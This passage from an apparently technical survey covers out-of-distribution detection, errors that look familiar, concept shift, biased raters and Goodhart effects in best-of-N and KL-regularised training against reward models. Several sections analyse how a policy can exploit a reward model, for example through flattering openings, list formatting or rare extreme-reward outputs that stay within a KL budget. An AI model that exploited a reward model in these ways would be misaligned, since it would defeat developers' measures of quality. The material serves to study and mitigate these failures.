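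Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting labels but not for using all the features that identify a cat. They propose an objective that also penalizes any information about the class in the numbers the classifier ignores.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what people see without altering a classifier's prediction. Changing 20 pixels, for instance, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. They tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to ignore small changes, so that attackers couldn't fool them with imperceptible noise. One came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, changing each pixel by less than a set amount would not alter a correct prediction. On 50 digits that one of the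 researchers edited by hand within that limit, its predictions matched human judges' labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but keeping the same prediction is an error when an edit changes the digit.

This experiment is weaker evidence about feature-based detectors than Jacobsen's, because Tramèr and colleagues held the prediction fixed but not the features. They also cite other work in which the final-layer outputs of robust networks were harder to match across classes.

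Their theoretical result applies more widely. A distance is aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. With such a distance, copying the label of a new input's nearest neighbor would always give the right answer, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A distance that exposed all of a classifier's mistakes would have to be at least as good as a perfect classifier.

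### Why modeling the raw inputs also fails

If a detector misses new inputs because a classifier has discarded the relevant features, it seems natural to use a density model instead. A density model learns how common different kinds of input are, and the detector can flag inputs to which the model assigns low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that a density model can assign higher density to an unfamiliar kind of image than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 and measured the bits per dimension it assigned to images, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, while images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of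 density model behaved the same way, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Their analysis attributes the gap largely to how much the images vary. If a density is shaped like a wide bell, new inputs that cluster tightly around its center will have higher density than most of the data it was fitted to.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a flawless density model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, which is highest near 1. If we record x² instead, the density is uniform. If we record x⁴, the density is highest near 0. All three versions contain the same information about the same objects, but a detector that flags low density would flag different objects in each. Le Lan and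 Dinh conclude that developers need to state explicitly what they know about which inputs should count as anomalies.

Another method checks whether an input's density is typical of the training data, so an unusually high density also raises an alarm. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for several such methods on CIFAR-10. One typicality test reached an AUROC of 0.87 against images of house numbers, while a diffusion model's plain likelihood scored 0.09. Against CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, the typicality test scored only 0.55.

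### How defenders of feature-based detection respond

Some failures occur because the features don't fit the score's assumptions, and these are simple to fix. The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that for many networks, the length (norm) of the feature vector varies far more than this allows. Images with longer vectors received higher scores, regardless of familiarity. This also explains why some detectors accept a plain black image. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and it requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

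Other reported failures come from mistakes in the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly new class, memos, had been in the model's training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. Such a leak can't explain the result for dogs, which Li and colleagues kept out of training, and an audit of 24 standard benchmark pairings found no similar leaks. Even in properly built tests, Balachandran found that detectors did not use all the information in the features. When the new class was messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, detectors without examples of it scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier with examples reached 0.88.

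The strongest reply is that better representations make the problem much smaller. Barkley and colleagues used features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without any further training, and fitted a single Mahalanobis distance to unlabeled familiar images. Detection improved steadily with the size of the network:

| Familiar images / new images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
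| 200 ImageNet classes / SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes / NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The entries are AUROCs, and SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of new classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's. With the large network, a more elaborate detector did about as well as the simpler one, which suggests that the features matter more than the formula. Language models showed a similar trend on unfamiliar kinds of user requests.

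These networks learned from a broad range of images and did not have to separate a short list of classes, so they may keep distinctions that an ordinary classifier drops. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this explanation. DINOv2 was a strong detector without further training, but it did worse on three of four sets of new images after being trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, Barkley and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training helped.

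High scores on these benchmarks may also overstate how well the detectors handle real novelty. A very large collection of training images probably includes many of the objects that the benchmarks treat as new. Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply when a network's earlier training had included the larger collection those images came from.

Even detectors that use the best features can still miss most out-of-distribution images on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) assembled out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's validation set and tried 21 detectors on several networks trained or adapted with ImageNet's labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best combination, a seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 with a variant of Müller and Hein's score, missed 64.4% of these images. The worst network missed 80.2% even with its best detector.

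### The cost of noticing more

Every new input differs from the training data in some way, and most of the differences are harmless, so a representation fine enough to register every difference would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, where dogs and cats are equally common overall. A model that tracks each breed separately would rate any dog as about a hundred times more unusual than any cat, because each dog breed is so much rarer. A coarser representation that records only "dog" or "cat" works better for detecting other animals.

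That coarser representation would be useless to someone who wanted to detect a new breed. The right level of detail therefore depends on which differences make the model's output wrong, and a developer usually has to choose it before knowing which inputs will arrive. For a reward model, features that respond to a single altered digit in a calculation may also respond to a harmless change of wording. Two reward models can have features that respond to different changes, so answers that exploit a reward model may stand out in the features of one and look ordinary in those of another.

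## How familiar inputs come to be scored wrongly

Better features cannot prevent every familiar-looking error, because a model can be wrong even about inputs it was trained on. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified 127 of the 50,000 photographs in its own training set. Familiar-looking errors have at least five causes. The correct answer can change after training, either because an unrecorded variable has changed or because people have changed the standard for a correct answer. The model can also be wrong from the start, because its raters share a bias, it learned a shortcut, or training averaged away a rare subgroup.

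### An unrecorded variable changes

The correct label often depends on something that the records leave out. Write U for this hidden variable. The rule that a model can learn from the recorded inputs is then an average over the values of U:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) · P(u | X)

Even if the full rule, P(Y | X, U), never changes, P(Y | X) can change if U becomes more or less common among cases with the same recorded inputs, X.

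In the simplest example, the label equals U and the recorded inputs carry no information about it. Suppose U is 1 in 10% of training cases. The best a model can do is always guess 0, which is wrong 10% of the time. If U is later 1 in 90% of cases, the same guess is wrong 90% of the time, although the recorded inputs are identical.

More training data would not have helped. With 10,000 training cases, the model's estimate that 10% of labels are 1 has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero and the members of an ensemble would give nearly the same estimate.

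If the developer had recorded U, the same change would have been a covariate shift. The rule "the label equals U" holds in both periods, so a model that had learned this rule would make no errors, and a test on batches of inputs would detect the rise in U from 10% to 90%. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what the developer recorded.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a likely example in US census data. They trained models on Californians to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year and applied them to people in Puerto Rico. The relationship between the inputs and income differed most between the two places for groups such as college-educated people in business and education. Such jobs often need good communication, but the nine inputs did not include English proficiency. Adding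 it cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. It made no significant difference for models moved from California to South Dakota, so a variable that explains one failure may not explain another.

### The standard for a correct answer changes

People sometimes change how they judge the same facts, as when the heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, or when developers revise their instructions to a reward model's raters. Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) note in *When Shift Happens* that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households in different states can get different answers.

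When the standard is a threshold, the model misjudges cases that fall between the old and new values. Suppose one state's income limit is $2,000 a month and another's is $2,500. A model that learned the lower limit will treat every household in the second state with an income between the two limits as ineligible. More precise income records would not help. The developer would have to tell the model which state's rule applies and train it on examples from both.

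### Raters share a bias

Suppose a flattering answer is worth 5 points, but raters add one point for the flattery. Their ratings average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of an average of n ratings is 1/√n, so it shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the bias stays at one point.

| Number of ratings | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
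| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.000 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of bias² and standard error². More ratings narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, so after 100 ratings a typical 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 6.2 and excludes the true value of 5.

An ensemble does not expose the bias. Each member's estimate is the true value, plus the bias, plus a random error of its own. Subtracting one member's estimate from another's cancels both the true value and the bias, so the members' disagreement reflects only their random errors. If each member learned from a separate set of 100 ratings, their estimates would scatter by about 0.1 points, although all of them would be about one point too high. Members trained on the same ratings also share the sampling error in those ratings, so they may agree even more closely. (The section on how often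 exploited errors look familiar covers this problem in real reward-model ensembles.)

Novelty scores also miss the reward model's bias toward flattery, because its training data includes many flattering answers that raters approved. Testing the model on held-out ratings can miss the bias too, since the same people supplied them. If the reward model gives flattery one extra point on its own scale, it predicts that a rater will prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 73% of the time, and new ratings from the same people may well confirm that prediction.

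### The model learns a shortcut

A training set can contain an easy cue that happens to match the correct label. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a training set in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Color separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn to ignore noses and whiskers and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. If the model's features record little besides color, a detector that uses them won't flag the dog as unusual either. This is the loss of distinctions described in the previous section.

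Relying on a cue that is usually right can cause errors on inputs that even a novelty detector with perfect features would accept as familiar. Suppose color matches the correct label in 95% of training cases, and the model relies on it. The model gets the other 5% wrong, but these exceptions are in the training data, so new cases like them are not very unusual. If exceptions rise to 30% of cases after deployment, the error rate also rises to 30%. Tests on data like the training set would still show 95% accuracy, so the developer may have little reason to look further.

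### A rare subgroup is averaged away

Training usually minimizes the average error, so a small group has little influence on what the model learns. If 1% of training cases follow the opposite rule from the rest, a model that applies the majority's rule to every case is still 99% accurate. Learning the exception could raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a simple model might lose more than that on the majority by fitting the exception.

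*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes this problem in software that keeps advertisements off hateful web pages. Hate speech is rare, and some kinds are much rarer than others. A classifier's designers could easily overlook pages expressing hatred of dwarves or of data miners, both real cases that the paper mentions. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, by Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022), studies models that predict which students will succeed in online courses. The models were confidently wrong about some students, and the paper attributes such errors to training data with too few students of certain kinds. A teacher who trusted a wrong prediction might not help a student who needed it.

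A good novelty score may flag members of a rare subgroup if the recorded inputs set the subgroup clearly apart. The detector misses errors on a subgroup's members when they resemble the majority in everything it measures, as when a hateful page uses the vocabulary of harmless ones. If nothing in the inputs identifies the subgroup, membership is an unrecorded variable, and growth in the subgroup changes P(Y | X), as in the example with U.

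### How often the rule changes

Most of the evidence on frequency comes from tabular data, such as census records, and measures changes in P(Y | X) without separating their causes.

Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of datasets, training models on one dataset and applying them to the other. Most of the pairs compared different places, such as two US states. To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares a model's error under the old and new rules on a mix of inputs common to both datasets. Suppose the error is 10% on the old data, 12% on the shared mix under the old rule, 20% on the same mix under the new rule, and 21% on the new data. The changed rule then accounts for 8 points of the 11-point increase, and changed inputs for the other 3.

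According to the introduction to the first version of the paper, 80% of the drops were mainly due to a changed rule, while according to its analysis, the changed rule caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. On either figure, changed rules were the main reason for failure in these data. But the figures may not apply to richer records, since some of the datasets held only seven or nine facts about each case, leaving out many variables. They may also be less relevant to changes over time, since changed inputs mattered more than the changed rule in a comparison of New York health-insurance records from 2010 and 2017.

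*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the rule is ill-defined if the old and new data contain different kinds of input, because there are no shared cases on which to compare the old and new rules.

The rule linking inputs to labels seems to change more often in tables than in images. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which used 7,650 pairs of census datasets, argues that shifts in computer vision are mostly changes in the inputs because people label images consistently. It attributes the frequent rule changes in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label.

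Reddy and colleagues later tested eight other prediction tasks, including hospital readmission, diabetes and food stamps, and reported a changed rule in every one. However, seven of their eight estimates are larger than is mathematically possible for a yes-or-no label, so they are poor evidence of how much the rules changed. In a separate, more informative experiment, researchers gave a standard tree-based model either all the available inputs or only a small set, conservatively chosen as causes of the outcome. Its average accuracy in new settings was 77.0% with all the inputs and 69.9% with the small set. The gap in accuracy between old and new settings was also smaller with all the inputs, at 8.2 points rather than 11.3. A middle set, which added other inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, did almost as well as the full set, at 76.7%. These results fit the explanation that a rule appears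 to change less when more of the relevant variables are recorded.

The most encouraging evidence for label-free warnings comes from the social sciences. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies in which teams at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education and similar traits did not fully explain why results varied between sites, so the rule had changed as well. On a standardized scale, however, the change in inputs often set an upper limit on the change in the rule. A large shift in inputs could therefore warn that the rule may have changed a lot, and a small shift would be somewhat reassuring.

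This pattern makes sense if sites differ in many small, random ways, which Jin and colleagues think is typical of carefully controlled replications. They do not expect it to hold if, for example, one study recruits students and another middle-aged people. The pattern also gives no protection against a deliberate change of standard, which can be large even when the inputs stay the same.

### Detecting errors versus detecting unfamiliar inputs

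Familiar-looking errors affect how researchers should compare detectors. Guérin and colleagues tested six real monitors as well as the perfect novelty detector described earlier. The monitors ranked differently when the task was to find unfamiliar images than when it was to find the classifier's errors. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the features of training images and flags any new image whose features fall outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images.

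Guérin and colleagues also improved a simple version of this monitor by leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong, because those images stretched its boxes. It then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, with little change in the share of its alarms that were correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise counts misclassified training examples among the cases a monitor should reject, even though they are familiar by definition.

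*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison of thirteen confidence scores on six image datasets. The tests included ordinary images, corrupted images, new kinds of object within known classes, and entirely new classes.

To evaluate each score, they used it to rank all predictions from most to least confident. They then accepted the top one, the top two and so on, and recorded the error rate among the accepted predictions each time. The average of these rates is the area under the risk–coverage curve. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong and ranks last, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If the wrong prediction ranks first, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%.

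The table compares two of the scores on a vision transformer, a modern type of image network. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images (CIFAR-100) | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known classes (CIFAR-100) | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue images from a different hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| House numbers mixed with everyday photographs | 5.3% | 4.9% |

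Mahalanobis distance did better only in the last row, where the new images look nothing like the familiar ones. No published method beat the classifier's top probability across the whole range of tests. Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic puts the top probability at a disadvantage, because it rounds many high values to exactly 1 and loses their order. On one dataset, switching to 64 bits raised the top probability's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.889 to 0.944.

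The result shows that novelty scores are often the wrong tool for finding errors, but not that confidence is a safe replacement. Many errors still have high confidence scores, and none of the tests changed the correct label of a familiar image.

More recent work, including *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) on aircraft landing, has kept the focus on errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the model normally relies on are absent. These features can be absent even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. This check could catch some errors that a novelty score misses, but probably not those caused by a learned shortcut. For example, if a model relies on color, a white dog could still activate its color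 feature, and the prediction would pass the check.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to respond to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. It works with models that read a labeled table and predict labels for new rows without retraining. The detector briefly adjusts the last part of the model with two goals, staying correct on a small set of familiar labeled cases and contradicting the model's earlier predictions on a new, unlabeled batch. If the batch resembles the familiar cases, the goals conflict and the error on the labeled cases stays high. If the batch is different, the model can meet both goals more easily, so an unusually low error on the labeled cases triggers an alarm.

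The detector matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful shifts across 14 datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also permuted the correct labels while leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its baseline on nine of ten datasets. The proof in the section on changed rules predicts this result, since the detector receives no labels from the new batch.

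### Confident mistakes

Researchers call cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong "unknown unknowns". If a detector uses the classifier's top probability as its novelty score, every unknown unknown is a familiar-looking error. A distance-based score might still flag some of them.

Random checks rarely find such cases. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, when one page in a thousand is hateful. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Reviewing the cases where the model is least sure finds more errors per page, but it steers reviewers away from errors the model makes with high confidence.

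They therefore paid people to find pages the classifier would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the classifier was 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless.

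Because people earned more for confident mistakes, that quarter is not an estimate of how common such mistakes are in normal use, but it does show that people could find them at low cost. The errors seemed to form coherent groups that the model had missed entirely, as one would expect if a neglected subgroup or a shortcut had caused them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this clustering to automate the search for errors. Their method groups confident predictions that have similar inputs and similar confidence, and a person then provides the true label for one case at a time. The method samples more often from groups where many errors have already been found, but it also samples from groups that have had few cases labeled. For instance, once a person has labeled a few white dogs, the search can concentrate on other white animals that the model classifies as cats.

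The search depends on inputs that distinguish the group where the model fails. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without them, it can do no better than choosing cases at random. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) addresses such missing inputs and argues for collecting new features instead of more labels. In the example with the hidden variable U, errors make up 10% of every group during training, so a person could label thousands of cases without learning which ones to distrust unless they also recorded U.

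## What optimization does when unfamiliar options are penalized

Familiar-looking errors become more common when a system searches for outputs with high scores, because the search is more likely to select overrated outputs. Developers can steer the search away from unfamiliar outputs by subtracting a novelty penalty from each score. This removes errors that look unfamiliar, but the search then favors overrated outputs that look familiar enough to avoid the penalty.

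### The penalized objective

Developers can apply the penalty that Yu and colleagues use for reward models to any proxy. Since a proxy equals the true value plus an error, the system then chooses the candidate with the highest

penalized score = proxy − λ · novelty = true value + error − λ · novelty

The penalty offsets errors that grow with novelty. It subtracts the same amount from equally novel candidates, so their order doesn't change. An overrated answer that is as familiar as a good one but has a higher proxy score therefore ranks above it at every value of λ.

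In an example from Yu and colleagues, a wrong answer to a word problem about laundry had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates. The penalty moved it to 996th place. They think this probably happened because the answer ignored an instruction about how to format the final number. An answer with the same faulty arithmetic in the required format would probably have kept more of its reward.

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the penalty improved accuracy but didn't eliminate the reward model's errors. Accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0%. Choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%, so the reward model still lowered accuracy even with the penalty.

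### Ten thousand candidates

Suppose the true values of 10,000 candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores 9,800 of them at their true value, but overrates 100 familiar candidates by 3 points and 100 unfamiliar ones by 5. The system accepts every candidate that scores above a threshold.

With the bar at 2.5, each accurately scored candidate has a 0.62% chance of passing, and about 61 pass. Overrated candidates pass with a true value of only −0.5 if they are familiar and −2.5 if they are unfamiliar, so 69 familiar and 99 unfamiliar ones pass. Of the 229 accepted candidates, 30% are familiar errors and 43% are unfamiliar ones.

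Now subtract 5 points from every unfamiliar candidate. This cancels their advantage exactly, and on average fewer than one passes.

| Bar and penalty | Honest | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Familiar share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, no penalty | 61 | 69 | 99 | 30% | 0.91 |
| 2.5, penalty | 61 | 69 | 1 | 53% | 1.60 |
| 4, no penalty | 0.3 | 16 | 84 | 16% | 0.50 |
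| 4, penalty | 0.3 | 16 | 0 | 98% | 1.58 |

At the lower bar, the penalty cut the number of accepted errors from about 169 to 70 and raised the average true value from 0.91 to 1.60. The number of familiar errors stayed at 69, and their share rose to 53% only because the penalty had removed the unfamiliar ones.

Raising the score threshold to 4 leaves about 16 candidates, and 98% of them are familiar errors. Accurate scores above 4 are extremely rare, while a familiar overrated candidate can reach 4 with a true value of only 1. Among candidates with a score of s, the ratio of familiar errors to accurately scored candidates is e^(3s − 4.5)/98, which grows about twentyfold with each extra point.

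The number of familiar errors can also rise if the system accepts a fixed number of candidates instead of using a fixed bar. Without the penalty, the top 100 contain about 16 familiar errors and 84 unfamiliar ones. With it, they contain about 63 familiar errors and 37 honest candidates. The penalty still improves the selection, but familiar errors fill many of the places it frees.

Some of the assumptions favor the penalty. The novelty score separates the groups perfectly, the penalty is the right size, and no honestly scored candidate is unfamiliar, so the penalty never discards a good one. The 98% depends mainly on how much the proxy overrates familiar candidates. If it overrated them by 1 point instead of 3, their share would be about 10% at the lower bar and 30% at the higher one. The number of such candidates matters less at the higher bar. If there were only 10, each overrated by 3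 points, their share would be 10% at the lower bar but 83% at the higher one.

An overrated candidate can still be good. With the penalty, the average true value of accepted candidates is 1.81 at a bar of 2, falls to 1.32 at a bar of 3, and rises to 1.58 at a bar of 4. It rises again because every familiar error has the same 3-point advantage, so the proxy still ranks candidates with these errors correctly against each other. If the errors vary in size without a limit, the results can be much worse.

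### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which require only choosing options by their score.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the score. Their simplest model is

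proxy = true value + random noise

If the true value and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Higher scores still indicate better candidates, but the gap between score and value widens as scores rise. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate only for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and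 notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal kind.

A novelty penalty therefore counters extremal Goodhart if the detector flags outputs outside the region where the proxy works, but it does not counter regressional Goodhart. In the example, the unfamiliar errors are extremal. The familiar ones are closer to regressional, because they pass the bar when a large error raises their scores. The match is inexact, since simple noise would be as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

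The other two effects, causal and adversarial Goodhart, involve someone acting on the system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection will produce longer answers that are no more informative but still look familiar.

### When a policy can stay close and still exploit the proxy

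Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize its whole policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each possible output. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs y. Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small KL divergence means that the new policy's outputs are, on average, about as likely under the original policy as under the new one.

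In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. If the rewards of the original policy's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models.

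The proof works by moving a small amount of probability to outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose an output of the original policy earns a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for every x ≥ 1. The table shows the effect of a new policy that produces outputs with rewards above a threshold more often and otherwise behaves like the original.

| Reward threshold | Original frequency | New frequency | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
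|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but the KL divergence is about 500 times smaller in the second. With a standard normal reward, by contrast, producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change to the policy keeps its average near the original model's, even though the proxy reward can grow without limit. This part of the argument doesn't require the proxy's errors to be independent of the true value. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely find policies far from the original. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence. Under a cap, they argue, making rare exploits more extreme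 may raise the proxy reward more than improving ordinary answers would.

They also proved a reassuring result. If the errors and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence is essential. In one of their counterexamples, the true value is standard normal, and errors affect only outputs with a true value between −1 and 1. These errors are normal and average zero, but they spread widely enough for middling outputs to take nearly all the highest scores. The average true value of outputs above a rising bar then levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the upper edge of the affected range need the least help from error.)

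*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-N sampling when the true value is bounded. With independent normal errors, more candidates always help. With independent errors whose tail is exactly exponential, the benefit levels off. With heavier tails, the highest-scoring candidate eventually has only an average true value as more candidates are added. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the result can be even worse when the errors and the true value both have power-law tails and the errors' tail is heavier. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value.

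Errors that depend on output quality can do as much damage as heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst outputs. In one of their simulations where best-of-N failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### What real reward models show

The evidence suggests that current reward models are mostly light-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random word fragments looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model. Starling's rewards for random fragments were ambiguous.

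Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found was so unlikely that a chat model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme rewards elsewhere. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent of the true value, and they think this dependence may explain why optimizing reward models does harm even when the tails are light.

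Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. One reward model did best with 2 candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32 candidates. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by up to 17.1 points. One of these was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, so the light tails that Kwa and colleagues observed probably gave no protection here. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, although a search wider than 32 candidates could reveal more errors.

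Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for roughly how far a search can go before wrong answers take over. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

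N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

candidates. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, that happens at about 7 candidates. If a novelty penalty removed enough strange wrong answers to cut the 1.5 to 1.25, it would happen at about 3,000. The penalty would then be very useful for a search over 100 candidates and insufficient for one over 10,000.

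Penalizing the policy with Rényi divergence can address the weakness of KL divergence, because Rényi divergence increases much more when a very rare output becomes common. In the second row of the table above, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of reward distributions, a fixed cap on Rényi divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise.

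The open reward models that Zhang and colleagues used looked light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the training rewards to powers such as 8. They used the score from a stronger reward model to stand in for the true value. Under a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the original. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship between the proxy reward and the stronger model's score. But limiting the proxy's growth doesn't correct its errors, so a policy within the budget can still favor overrated answers.

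### Ordinary answers in an unusual mix

A novelty score rates one output at a time, while a KL penalty compares a policy's whole distribution of outputs with the original model's. Either can miss changes that the other catches. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy is almost unchanged overall, but one output in 100,000 is something the original model almost never produced. A novelty detector might flag that output.

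The opposite can happen too. Suppose a model used to open 20% of its answers with praise for the question and now does so in 90%. Each answer is as familiar as before, so a penalty on single outputs doesn't discourage the shift, but the KL divergence is at least 1.15. Counting the openings in 100 answers would make the change obvious, since the old policy would produce about 20 with praise, give or take 4, but it wouldn't show whether the new answers are worse. The section on how often exploited errors look familiar reports a measured shift of this kind, toward answers in list format.

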